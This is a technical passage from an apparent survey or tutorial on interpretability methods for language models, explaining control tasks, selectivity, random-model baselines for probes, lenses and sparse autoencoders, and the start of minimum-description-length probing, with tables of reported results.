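Even a decoder that has memorized every tag in its training data can only guess the tags of new words. Its best possible accuracy on the control task is therefore

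ceiling = s + (1 − s) · c

where s is the share of test words whose type occurred in the training data and c is the accuracy of guessing. The measure itself is a subtraction:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A low ceiling on control-task accuracy can make a decoder look selective. Suppose that 10 percent of the test words did not appear in training and that the decoder guesses a tenth of those correctly. The ceiling is then 91 percent. A decoder with 97 percent accuracy on the real task would have a selectivity of 6 points even if it had memorized the whole random table.

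### Memorization in the ELMo experiments

Hewitt and Liang ran the test on the first contextual layer of ELMo. For part-of-speech tagging they found these accuracies, in percent:

| Decoder | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
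| Perceptron, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Perceptron, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

All six decoders score within half a point of each other on the real task, but their scores on the control task differ by almost 30 points. The large perceptrons learned an arbitrary assignment of tags to words nearly as well as they learned English parts of speech, so their accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo's activations contain parts of speech.

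The linear decoder's 71.2 percent may be more surprising, since people often choose linear decoders because they seem too simple to memorize much. But if N words have linearly independent activation vectors, a matrix can map each vector to any chosen answer, and up to d vectors of width d can be linearly independent. A few thousand common words make up most text, so by this argument an affine lens on GPT-J, whose activations have width 4,096, could also memorize a lot.

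Shrinking the perceptron's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 on the control task. Weight decay and smaller training sets could also raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy on the real task, but only at some settings. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular way of constraining probes at the time. It made the perceptrons slightly less selective, though it helped the linear decoder.

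The two kinds of decoder also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the perceptron often labeled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, where the annotators had labeled it singular. The linear decoder made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the perceptron picked up "plural" and "proper noun" as separate signals and combined them into a tag, which would be a small case of a decoder supplying content. They did not test this hypothesis.

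On dependency edge prediction, a perceptron with one hidden layer reached 92.3 percent accuracy on the real task and 93.0 on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. The simplest decoder, a bilinear one that scores pairs of words with a single matrix, had a selectivity of 6.6 but an accuracy of only 89.0. Either the bilinear decoder missed information that the perceptron could extract, or the perceptron did more of the parsing itself. These figures can't be compared with the ones for tagging, because learning one of three rules for a word is easier than learning one of 45 tags.

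The best-known result is that selectivity reverses the ranking of two ELMo layers. Earlier studies had found that the first contextual layer was slightly better than the second for parts of speech, and the linear decoder's accuracy followed the same order, at 97.2 percent on the first and 96.6 percent on the second. But selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang propose that the first layer makes words easier to identify, and that decoders trained on it rely more on word identity.

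That explanation is plausible, but the reversal comes entirely from the control task. Between the two layers, real accuracy fell by 0.6 points and control accuracy by 6.0. A layer can therefore be more selective because it encodes less about word identity, even if it represents grammar no better. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues later measured conditional gains on ELMo and found them slightly higher for the first layer. Selectivity was good reason to distrust the original ranking of the layers, but it doesn't establish the opposite ranking.

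### A control task for a lens

The method can be applied to a lens by replacing the random tags with random tokens. For example, a future-token lens like the ones Pal and colleagues trained could predict the token after next. The control task assigns each possible current token one random token, drawn from the real distribution of targets. If "in" is assigned "seven", then "seven" is the target wherever the current token is "in". A second lens of the same form learns to predict these targets from the same activations.

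This simple control is easier than the real task in one respect, because its target for "in" is always the same, whereas the token two places after "in" varies from text to text and even a perfect lens will often get it wrong. A lens that reads activations well could therefore have negative selectivity. This can be avoided by pairing each current token with another of similar frequency. Wherever the first token occurs, the target is the future token from a randomly chosen occurrence of the second. For example, the targets for "in" might be continuations of "with". The current token then predicts the target about as well as it does in real text, but the continuations it predicts are the wrong ones. If the lens is meant to match the model's output, the target can be the output distribution from the chosen occurrence of the second token.

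As with other comparisons between lenses, bits are more informative than accuracy:

lens selectivity = gain on the real task − gain on the control task

Each gain is the improvement over a bias-only decoder trained on the same targets. The two tasks need separate baselines because their target frequencies match only on average. In the simple version, the comma's target is drawn only once, and commas are so common that this draw can noticeably change how often that target occurs.

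Both lenses also need the same form, initialization, data, regularization and number of training steps. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains each control probe with the regularization penalty chosen for the corresponding real probe. The number of steps matters because a random table usually takes longer to learn than a rule. A tuned lens trained for the usual 250 steps may look selective even though it would have memorized far more in a longer run. The result then applies to that lens as trained, not to affine lenses in general.

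Equal training budgets can be too small for both decoders. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict token statistics from the activations of Pythia models. The average target in one task was −6.93, but at their learning rate the probe's constant term could move by only about 0.7 to 4.3 during training. Such a probe uses its weights on the mean activation as a substitute constant. A control probe has little else to learn, so its weights end up pointing almost entirely in the direction of the mean activation. The researchers avoided this problem by subtracting the mean from both the activations and the targets.

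They also found that control probes vary much more between runs than real ones. Across random seeds, how well a part-of-speech probe's directions lined up with the model's loss gradients varied about eight times as much on the control task as on the real one. A single control run is therefore not enough, so they averaged three.

### Splitting the data by word type

A control task measures memorization only if the same word types occur in the training and test data. If all the types in the test data are new, the control decoder can only guess, however much it has memorized.

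Wang and colleagues used both arrangements. Their seven classification tasks, such as part of speech and named-entity type, share word types between training and test. Their five tasks on token statistics share none, and for statistics of pairs and triples of tokens they drew one random value per pair or triple. They call the difference between real and control scores selectivity in both groups, but it discounts what the probe could have memorized only in the classification tasks, because memorization would not help the probe on the other five.

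A split by type is still valuable because it directly rules out memorization on the real task. At the end of training, the best linear probe on Pythia-1B explained 89 percent of the variance in token frequency for tokens that were not in the probe's training data, which it could not have done by memorizing the frequency of each training token.

It makes sense to test a lens on two sets. The first contains current tokens that also occurred in training, and the control task applies to this set. The second contains only current tokens held out of training, so the real lens's score on it can't come from a memorized table of current tokens. If the lens does much worse on the second set, it was probably relying on such a table. The held-out tokens should be as frequent as the others, and spelling variants of a word should be either all in training or all held out. If "Paris" with a leading space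 is in training and "Paris" without one is held out, their activations may be so similar that the lens can reuse what it memorized.

Holding out pairs of tokens is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues tested their probes only on new pairs whose two tokens had both occurred in training, so a probe could still use what it had memorized about either token alone. This matters because the probability of a token given the previous one splits into two parts:

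log p(current | previous) = log p(current) + PMI

The log-probability of a token given the previous one is the sum of two parts. The first depends on the current token alone, and the second, pointwise mutual information (PMI), is how much the previous token changes the log-probability. On Pythia-1B, the best probe explained 82 percent of the variance in the sum but 63 percent of the variance in the PMI. For triples, the figures were 76 percent for the whole quantity and only 18 percent for the part that the third token adds. A lens tested on new pairs can likewise score well largely from one of the two tokens, so the relevant measure is its gain over a table of single tokens.

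### Other uses of random labels

Many later papers use the name "control task" for any experiment with random labels. What such an experiment measures depends on what the random answers are attached to:

| Random answers attached to | What carries over to fresh data | What control accuracy measures |
|---|---|---|
| Word type, same types in training and test | A table of words and answers | How much the decoder can memorize from these activations |
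| Word type, new types in the test | Only the frequencies of the answers | Guessing |
| Single example | Only the frequencies of the answers | Guessing, or leakage between training and test data |
| Whole sequence | How answers depend on position | Guessing from position |
| Position | A table of positions and answers | How well the decoder can read position |

Hewitt and Liang mention work from 2017 that used labels drawn separately for each example to show that neural networks can fit pure noise. But that result concerns training data. On fresh data, a linear decoder and a very large perceptron will both score at chance, so subtracting that score only corrects for guessing.

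This makes some reports of high selectivity hard to interpret. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) tests perceptrons on activations from BERT and a small Llama model, and describes the control labels only as randomly sampled. It concludes that its probes are highly selective because control accuracy was well below real accuracy on all five tasks. But if the labels were random for each example, any decoder that had learned the real task would have looked selective. The survey by Barez and colleagues defines control tasks as random labels assigned to inputs, which is ambiguous in the same way.

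In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) builds a control by giving each input the complete label sequence of another input, which preserves any tendency for certain labels to occur at certain positions. The models track a state as they read, such as whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones so far. On this odd-or-even task, control accuracy stayed between 49.8 and 50.2 percent, where guessing from position gives 50.0, while probes trained on the real labels reached nearly 100 percent at their best layers. This is good evidence that the real score doesn't come from position or leaked data. The control doesn't measure how much the probe can memorize, although the paper presents it as selectivity following Hewitt and Liang. Their original design wouldn't have worked here either, because the input has only two word types, 0 and 1, so a decoder would have had just two answers to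 memorize.

A control task should attach its random answers to whatever the decoder might be looking up. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trains probes to separate successful from failed states taken from chains of reasoning, and the obvious shortcut is to use a state's position in the chain. The paper uses two controls. One gives every state at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by working out the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe can learn only each position's success rate. Against the second control, all 50 probes at the main layers had positive selectivity. It averaged 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The position shortcut therefore does not explain the probes' results.

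### Dependence on word identity

Control tasks are supposed to isolate the decoder. Since the answers are random, the activation cannot contain them, so any success should be due to the decoder alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this reasoning on GPT-2 and found that it fails. They assigned each word a random tag and trained three decoders: a linear classifier, a perceptron, and a trained prefix that makes GPT-2 itself output the tag. Then they reset GPT-2's weights to random values and trained the decoders again. These were the control accuracies, in percent:

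| Decoder | Trained GPT-2 | GPT-2 with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 48.8 | 35.8 |
| Perceptron | 69.6 | 45.7 |
| Trained prefix | 74.5 | 7.7 |

The linear classifier and the perceptron had the same capacity in both columns, so the change in the activations must account for their drop. The prefix's drop is much larger but is weaker evidence of this, because GPT-2 does the decoding in that case, and resetting its weights changed the decoder as well as the activations.

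A decoder has to recognize a word before it can look up the word's tag, so control accuracy depends both on how much the decoder can store and on how easily it can identify the word from the activation. Training a language model can make words easier or harder to identify. Hewitt and Liang also tested an untrained network that took ELMo's trained word vectors as input. The linear decoder's control accuracy on this network was 75.7 percent, higher than on either trained layer. The words were probably easy to identify because the untrained network had passed their vectors along without replacing them with anything else.

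Selectivity is still a fair way to compare two decoders on the same activations, since both have the same chance to identify the word. It is fair for comparing two layers or two models only if word identity is equally easy to read in both. The conditional method from the previous section reduces this problem by giving the decoder the current token's embedding along with the activation, in both the real and the control task. Every decoder can then identify the word, so any remaining difference in control accuracy depends much less on how well each layer preserves word identity.

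### Computation that control tasks miss

The other main objection is that memorizing random answers differs from computing structured ones. A random table has no structure, so a decoder can learn it only by storing each entry, but computing a simple function may need very little storage.

The exclusive-or decoder has high selectivity even when the model never computed the exclusive-or. Its two input bits carry no information about the word's identity, so it could not learn a random table of labels for thousands of words. With two equally common labels, its control accuracy stays near 50 percent. Its selectivity is therefore about 50 points, close to the highest possible value.

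Splitting the data by word type doesn't rule out a probe that computes the answer itself. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) trains linear probes to read how many times a letter occurs in a word, and argues that control tasks are unnecessary because no word or token type appears in both training and test data. This split does address memorization, since memorizing the training words wouldn't help with new ones. But if the activation has separate signals for an "r" near the start of the word and an "r" near the end, a linear probe can get the count by adding them. Success on new words therefore shows that the probe follows a general rule, but not whether the model had already computed the total.

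A control for computation would need random answers with some structure. One could train the decoder on a combination of two properties that it can easily read from the activation, choosing a combination that the model has no apparent reason to compute. An example is the exclusive-or of whether the sentence contains a number and whether its first word is a pronoun. A decoder that easily learns such combinations can also learn to combine properties for the real task, so its success there would be little evidence of whether the model or the decoder did the computation. The test isn't conclusive, because a model may happen to compute combinations that serve no purpose, but it addresses the objection more directly than a random table can.

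### Interpreting high and low selectivity

Barez and colleagues put control-task baselines first among their recommended standards for probing research. They say high selectivity indicates that the activation encodes the property, while low selectivity leaves open whether the probe exploited something else. They are right about low selectivity but overstate what high selectivity shows.

High selectivity shows that the decoder, as trained, could not have reached its score on the real task by memorizing an arbitrary answer for each word. The decoder could still have computed the answer itself, or read a different property that correlates with the right one.

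Low selectivity means that the decoder could have memorized its answers, but doesn't show that it did. On ELMo's part-of-speech tags, for example, the large perceptron had a selectivity of only 4.5, but a linear decoder that could memorize much less reached the same accuracy on the real task. When selectivity is low, the next step is to shrink the decoder and check whether accuracy on the real task drops.

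A decoder needs to memorize less for the real task than for the random one, because real tags follow patterns across words. Words ending in "-ly", for example, are mostly adverbs. Selectivity therefore does not divide the linear decoder's 97.2 percent into 71.2 points from memorizing and 26.0 from the activation. Codelengths can measure how hard each task was for the decoder to learn, which accuracy does not show.

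Recent papers often use selectivity as a routine correction or a threshold. Wang and colleagues use it instead of raw accuracy to track 12 properties during the training of two Pythia models, and Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, counts an answer as decodable only if a perceptron's selectivity reaches 0.05. A paper that uses such a threshold needs to report the control accuracy and its ceiling too, because a selectivity of 0.05 could come from a decoder that memorized almost everything or from one that could barely do either task.

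Decoders that predict future tokens are commonly checked against token frequencies. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trains linear probes to predict tokens several places ahead in ordinary text. At eight tokens ahead, the probes' accuracy was indistinguishable from that of a table of token frequencies at every layer of all three models. A control task adds nothing at that distance, because there is no accuracy above the baseline to explain. At shorter distances, where probes do better than the frequency table, a probe could still be looking up likely continuations of the current token, and a control task can show how much capacity it has to do so.

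Control tasks are more important for nonlinear decoders. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) predicts future tokens with a perceptron that reads activations from all layers and all earlier positions at once, and warns that scores from such probes can be confounded. The experiment's vocabulary has only 32 tokens, so a control that assigned one random answer to each current token would be far too easy, much as in the odd-or-even task. Assigning random answers to sequences of several tokens would be a better test, because a perceptron that reads the whole prefix could be memorizing such sequences.

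## Randomly initialized models as a baseline

A control task keeps the activations and replaces the answers. A random-model baseline keeps the real answers and replaces the model. The experimenter takes a network with the studied model's architecture and untrained weights, runs the same text through it, and trains the same kind of decoder on its activations. This network has learned no grammar and no facts, so the decoder's success there must come from the input text, the architecture and the decoder itself. The trained model gets credit only for the difference:

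gap = score on the trained model − score on the untrained model

For losses, where lower is better, the gap is the loss on the untrained network minus the loss on the trained one. Decoders on untrained networks often score surprisingly well, so the gap can be much smaller than the trained network's score.

### Why untrained networks score well

A transformer with random weights transforms its input but preserves most of the information in it. The residual stream still contains each token's embedding, since every layer only adds to it. Even if the embeddings are random, each token has a different one, so a decoder can learn which vector belongs to which token. When the attention weights are small and random, attention spreads almost evenly over the earlier positions, so each position also receives something like an average of the tokens before it. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different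 prompts almost surely give different activations, and their theorem also applies to untrained networks.

Random layers can even do useful computation. A linear decoder can't recover the exclusive-or of two bits, a and b, from an activation that holds only those bits. But suppose a layer of random relu units takes the bits as input and adds its output to the residual stream. Let f(a, b) be the output of one unit. If f(1,1) + f(0,0) differs from f(1,0) + f(0,1), a linear decoder can combine that unit's output with a and b to get all four cases right. A layer with thousands of random units will almost certainly contain many such units, so a linear decoder can score 100 percent on the exclusive-or in an untrained network. The random-model baseline catches this case, which control tasks miss because the decoder has high selectivity.

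### Early findings on random encoders

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, studied LSTMs, the recurrent networks that most language models used before transformers. They trained perceptrons with 1,000 hidden units to predict each word's part of speech and supertag from the LSTMs' activations. A supertag is one of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbors. The table gives accuracies in percent for the first layer above the embeddings. The trained network is a language model that was trained on 63 million sentences, and the lookup table gives each word its most frequent tag.

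| Task | Share of labels used | Lookup table | Untrained network | Trained network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 | 3.0 |
| Parts of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 | 5.5 |
| Parts of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 | 7.6 |
| Supertags | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 | 23.0 |

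When the decoder was trained on all the labels, the untrained network scored 13.8 points higher than the lookup table on supertags, a larger gain than training the network added. With 1 percent of the labels, the untrained network scored lower than the lookup table on both tasks. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the decoder was identifying neighboring words and memorizing which combinations went with which tags, which takes many examples. To test this, they trained decoders to identify a neighboring word from a single activation. The decoders did worse on every trained network than on the untrained ones.

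The gap for parts of speech ranges from 3 to 20 points depending on how much data the decoder gets, so a single gap is hard to interpret without knowing the amount of data. A codelength combines performance at different amounts of data into one number, and researchers have computed codelengths for trained and random versions of ELMo.

The gap between the trained and untrained networks can also be misleading when comparing layers. On the second layer of the same language model, accuracy on parts of speech was 96.9 percent, only 0.2 points higher than on the first. But the gap more than doubled, to 6.4 points, nearly all because the untrained network's accuracy fell to 90.5 percent on the second layer. It makes sense to report both scores for every layer, and to compare the trained model with the untrained one's best layer as well as its matching layer.

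Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, represented sentences by putting random encoders on top of pretrained word vectors. They compared the best of three random designs with two well-known trained encoders on ten tasks, including sentiment and paraphrase detection. On average, the random encoder scored 1.7 points below InferSent and 0.4 above SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train. The comparison with SkipThought is somewhat unfair because SkipThought used older word vectors.

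They also found that the width of the vectors matters. Pooling 300-number word vectors gave 81.5 percent accuracy at classifying questions, and randomly projecting the word vectors to 4,096 numbers before pooling raised this to 88.8 percent. Comparing a 4,096-wide encoder with the 300-number vectors would therefore have counted the benefit of extra width in the encoder's favor.

Even a recurrent network with random weights preserves some information about word order. A decoder on such a network detected whether two adjacent words had been swapped with 62.9 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Decoders on the trained encoders InferSent and SkipThought reached 57.3 and 69.4 percent.

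Random networks are much worse than trained ones at carrying information over long distances. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) kept ELMo's word vectors and randomized everything above them. The learned weights accounted for over 70 percent of ELMo's improvement over plain word vectors, and the random network accounted for the rest. But when the decoder had to label the grammatical relation between two words, its score on the random network fell rapidly as the words moved apart. On the trained network, its score was only 7 points lower for words with eight tokens between them than for adjacent words. A high score on long-range relations is therefore less likely to be due to the architecture.

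### Choosing what to randomize

"Untrained" can mean several things, and each version gives the trained model credit for something different. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used three versions of the Pythia models:

| Version | Embeddings | Other weights | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved before training | Random | Random, at their original scale | Everything training changed |
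| Re-randomized throughout | Random, with trained mean and variance | Random, with trained mean and variance | Everything except the overall scale of the weights |
| Re-randomized between the embeddings and unembedding | Trained | Random, with trained mean and variance | What the layers learned |

The last version is usually the most informative for a lens. Trained embeddings contain a lot of information about each word, and together with the unembedding they can predict which token tends to follow which. If the untrained network has random embeddings, the gap between it and the trained network includes the effect of all this information, even though none of it comes from the layers.

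The scale of the weights determines how large each layer's update is compared with the embedding. When updates are small, the embedding dominates the residual stream at every depth and the current token stays easy to read, but large updates can obscure it. Heap and colleagues found that the re-randomized models resembled the trained model more than the model saved before training did, and they suspect that the weight norms are the reason.

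Other statistics of a trained network can matter too. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measured how well the input can be recovered from each layer of nine image models, then gave their random counterparts one property of the trained networks at a time. In five of the nine, a single property accounted for at least half of the squared gap between the trained and random networks. In AlexNet, matching activation sparsity accounted for 87 percent. Because each model was tested with eight controls, some of these results may be luck, but they suggest that a gap can reflect fairly crude statistics of the weights or activations.

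Detecting a small gap between trained and untrained networks also requires several random seeds. Zhang and Bowman's two untrained networks differed by 0.1 points on parts of speech with all the labels, but by 1.1 points on supertags with 1 percent of the labels. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applied the check to models of brain recordings, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one diagnostic task, a pretrained model scored 0.836 and the same architecture with random weights scored 0.835. One random network is too few to tell whether a small gap exists, but it is enough to show that the score of 0.836 was not evidence of anything learned in pretraining.

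The decoder on the untrained network also needs its own tuning, since random activations can have a very different scale. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) warns that in fine-tuning, a learning rate shared by the pretrained and random networks under-trains the random one and inflates the gap between them. Under-training may also explain part of the difference between Zhang and Bowman's 93.7 percent and the 47.9 percent that Li and colleagues found for parts of speech with a perceptron on an untrained GPT-2. Li and colleagues trained each decoder for only one pass through the data, though the architectures and datasets also differ.

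### A random baseline for a lens

A probe's labels come from outside the model, so they stay the same when the experimenter swaps in an untrained network. But a lens normally learns to match the studied model's own output, and an untrained network's output is meaningless. With the usual small initial weights, that output is also close to uniform over the vocabulary, whatever the prompt. A lens could match it almost perfectly by producing the same distribution every time, which would make the untrained model seem easier to read than the trained one. Heap and colleagues had the same problem with a score based on the model's prediction loss, which they say only makes sense for the trained model.

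The solution is to keep the trained model's output as the target and change only the activations:

random-model lens = softmax(U · norm(Bₗgₗ + bₗ)), trained to match p

gap in bits = loss of the random-model lens − loss of the ordinary lens

Here gₗ is the untrained network's activation for the same text and position, and Bₗ and bₗ are the weights trained on it. The unembedding U, the normalization and the target distribution p all come from the trained model, so both lenses predict the trained model's next token. Random-model baselines seem to be much rarer for lenses than for probes, so anyone building one has to work out some details.

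A tuned lens starts training from the identity, which works because a trained model's activations are already roughly in the form that its unembedding, U, can decode. If the untrained network has random embeddings, its activations don't have this relation to U, and 250 steps may be too few to find the right map. The lenses for both networks should therefore train until their losses stop falling.

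Low-rank lenses have a worse version of this problem. OmniLens cannot represent a full change of coordinates however long it trains, so its random-model baseline could look poor for that reason alone. Keeping the trained embeddings reduces both problems, and a full affine map is the safer choice.

The gap should also grow towards the last layer, regardless of what the lens reveals, because the target was computed from the trained model's activations. At the last layer, the identity map reproduces the trained model's output exactly, so the ordinary lens can reach a loss of zero, in which case the gap equals the entire loss of the random-model lens. The gaps at early and middle layers are therefore the ones worth examining.

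The score on the untrained network is almost a direct measurement of what the decoder can supply. Suppose a nonlinear lens returns "Paris" from an untrained network given a prompt about the capital of France. The network's layers did not retrieve that fact, so it came from the decoder or from the trained embeddings, if the experimenter kept them. In the extreme case, a transformer decoder that reads the untrained activations at every position is a new language model, trained to imitate the old one on a scrambled version of the text.

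In the invented example from the discussion of baselines, the bigram table had a loss of 3.1 bits and the tuned lens had a loss of 2.8. If the random-model lens reaches 2.9, then an affine map can get 0.2 bits of the 0.3-bit improvement from a scrambled record of the prompt. Only the remaining 0.1 bits depend on what the trained layers did.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The best-known recent use of untrained networks as a baseline is in work on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder decomposes an activation into a few directions, called latents, from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers then ask a language model to describe each latent from the texts that activate it most, and score the description by how well it predicts which tokens activate the latent. A high average score is supposed to mean that the autoencoder has found concepts used by the model under study.

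Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on trained and random versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell close to chance in a further control where each occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so they were at least somewhat informative. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, which fits an earlier finding that such scores distinguish trained from random single-layer transformers.

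The text that activates the latents explains the result. In the model saved before training, one latent at layer 12 was active on the word "trainers", and one at layer 4 on "papers". Latents like these are easy to describe, and the descriptions predict their activations well. In the trained model, a latent at layer 8 was active on phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in the trained model, while latents from the random versions stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. They conclude only that the average scores fail to show what autoencoders find in trained models, not that autoencoders find nothing there.

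If most test prompts contain a word that nearly determines the answer, a decoder that only identifies this word will do well on both trained and untrained networks. It would be better to include prompts where the answer depends on several words together, and to report the gap between trained and untrained networks separately for these prompts.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) fixes parts of the autoencoder at or near random values and leaves the studied models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, fully trained. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 on a test that edits the model's behavior, compared with 0.72. This tests whether the scores depend on what the autoencoder has learned, whereas the experiment by Heap and colleagues tests whether they depend on what the model has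 learned. The equivalent for a nonlinear lens would be to fix its hidden layer at random values and train only the rest.

### Uses in recent probing work

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares what probes can decode from language models during pretraining with what the models express in their output, and uses a probe on the untrained model as its baseline. On three groups of number-comparison tasks, this probe scored 0.86 to 0.89. The test pairs were new, but the individual numbers had appeared in the probe's training data, so the probe could learn a value for each number and compare the values itself. *Learning to Read Out* therefore concludes that these tasks do not show that the model encodes the comparison. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored below 0.56 on the same tasks, so that control alone would not have revealed the problem.

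*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for individual coordinates of the activation that pick out a concept, and the baseline supports this method. Average scores were 0.61 untrained and 0.80 trained for Qwen 3.5 4B, 0.60 and 0.76 for Gemma 3 4B, and 0.68 and 0.84 for Mistral 7B. None of 175 concepts reached the paper's threshold in untrained Qwen or Gemma, and 11 did in untrained Mistral. The paper used only one random seed, but the gaps are large and similar across the three models.

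A probe that does better on a trained model than on a randomly initialized one may still rely on spurious correlations, because training can make a spurious cue easier to read. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) trains probes to recognize the genre of a text from the activations of Mistral 7B, and argues that if they do better on the trained model than on a fully random version, they must rely on true representations and not on spurious correlations. But if legal texts in the data tend to contain section numbers, a trained model may represent section numbers clearly, and the probe could use those.

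Work on future tokens has mostly used baselines other than randomly initialized models. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) trains a future-token lens to test whether a model that is about to write "a" or "an" already represents the word that follows. In late layers, the lens's top-five agreement peaked at around 90 percent, far above its results at randomly chosen tokens. This is good evidence that these positions are special. *Where's the Plan?* uses a comparison with a table of token frequencies, which rules out a different explanation. Neither comparison measures how well the decoder could guess the later word from a scrambled record of the prompt. A lens trained on a randomly initialized model would measure this.

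### How the gap can mislead

Trained and untrained networks don't preserve the input equally well, so the subtraction doesn't isolate what training contributed. It can overestimate or underestimate that contribution.

Zhang and Bowman's results show how the gap between trained and untrained networks' scores can understate what the trained network learned. The untrained network preserved neighboring words better, which let the decoder reach 93.7 percent by memorizing combinations of words. The trained network had made parts of speech easier to read, as its score with few labels shows. When the decoder was trained on all the labels, the two networks' scores were only 3 points apart.

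The gap between the trained and untrained models can also overstate what the trained model has learned. Suppose the trained model only copies "France" to the last position of a prompt, while the untrained model mixes it with the other words. A decoder that has memorized a table of capitals will return "Paris" far more often from the trained model, even though that model's activation holds only the country.

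The control-task results of Li and colleagues on GPT-2, set beside their results on real parts of speech, give an idea of how large this effect can be. Accuracies are in percent:

| Decoder and task | Trained | Untrained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, real tags | 94.0 | 47.9 | 46.1 |
| Perceptron, random tags | 69.6 | 45.7 | 23.9 |
| Linear, real tags | 89.6 | 38.8 | 50.7 |
| Linear, random tags | 48.8 | 35.8 | 13.0 |

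The gaps on random tags probably exist because words are easier to identify in the trained network. Subtracting them from the gaps on real tags leaves about 22 points for the perceptron and 38 for the linear decoder. These differences only approximate what GPT-2 learned about grammar, because real tags take less memorizing than random ones. But the correction is large enough that a paper should report both gaps.

 

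### Small and negative gaps

A small gap between a decoder's scores on trained and untrained models means that its score on the trained model is no evidence of learning, since the decoder could have scored about as well on an untrained one. The trained model may still have the property. In the exclusive-or example, a linear decoder scores 100 percent on a trained model that has computed the answer, but it also scores 100 percent on an untrained network with enough random units, so the gap is zero.

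The next step is to make the decoder's job harder, with fewer examples, fewer parameters or longer distances between the relevant words. If a gap then opens between the trained and random models, training has made the property easier to extract. A stronger decoder tends to narrow that gap. In the extreme case, described by a theorem on nonlinear alignment maps, even random networks appear to implement a given algorithm.

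Changing the method of analysis can also reveal a difference between trained and randomly initialized models. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, looked for information about phonemes in speech models. For a model trained to match images with spoken captions, a classifier that read one moment of speech at a time showed only a minor difference between the trained and random versions, but methods that pooled activations over the whole utterance showed a clear one.

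A negative gap means that the decoder did better on the untrained network, often because training discarded information. Zhang and Bowman found that networks trained to reproduce their input sentence scored at most 93.1 percent on parts of speech, below the untrained network's 93.7. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) reports that one of its readouts recovered the correct classes better from a randomly initialized image network than from one trained with 80 percent of its labels corrupted.

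For a lens, a negative gap can be genuine in early layers, because a trained model may not yet have brought much context to the current position, while attention in a randomly initialized model spreads context everywhere from the start. Near the last layer, a negative gap almost certainly means that the lens was fitted badly, since an identity map would already come close to the model's output. Comparing the lens with the logit lens at the same layer is a quick way to check.

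## Measuring the decoder's effort in bits

Decoders can score well on random tags and on untrained networks. Researchers have often lowered those scores by limiting the decoder's training data or size. Zhang and Bowman cut the training labels to 1 percent, and Hewitt and Liang cut the decoder's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10. The results depended on the size of the cut, and there was no rule for choosing it.

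Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring the decoder's effort by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including any bits needed to convey the decoder. A decoder that needs many examples or many finely tuned weights makes the message longer, even if it ends up as accurate as one that needs fewer. Judging a model by the length of such a message is an idea from statistics that dates from 1978.

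### Sending labels to someone who has the activations

Suppose Alice has a list of activations and the correct label for each one. Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If there are K possible labels, she can ignore the activations and use the uniform code, which takes log₂K bits per label.

If Alice and Bob have the same trained decoder, she can use short codewords for labels to which the decoder gives a high probability. A label with probability q costs −log₂q bits, so a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/1,000 costs about ten. The total is

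data cost = Σᵢ −log₂ q(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where yᵢ is the label for activation hᵢ. This is the decoder's ordinary loss in bits, summed over the examples, so a decoder with a lower loss also compresses the labels better.

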